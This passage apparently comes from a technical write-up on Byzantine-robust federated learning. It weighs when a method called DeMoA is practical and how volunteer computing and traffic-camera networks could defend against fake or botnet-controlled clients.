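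DeMoA also becomes practical at this size. With ten million parameters, the server would need 200 GB to store one vector per device. The proof allows step sizes up to about 0.01/L, compared with 0.00001/L in the phone example. The guarantee is still modest. At 500 visits per device, it ensures at most a 13-fold reduction from the largest possible squared gradient at the start.

Volunteer computing, in which people lend a project their spare computer time, could fit this description. Volunteers' machines may run for hours at a time and keep returning for months. If the project supplies the training data, it can give every machine a random sample of the same data, so ζ² is zero and worker momentum can remove the remaining error. The project can also repeat some calculations to check them. But if anyone can join, the project needs registration or some other limit on fake clients, because a record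 of past behaviour can't protect against an attacker who owns most of the accounts.

Traffic cameras are a harder case. Mozaffari and colleagues use them as an example of devices that may already belong to botnets. An operator can register the cameras, and they are online often enough to build up a history. But each camera films only its own street, so even a long history may not be enough to distinguish a camera at an unusual junction from one controlled by a patient attacker.
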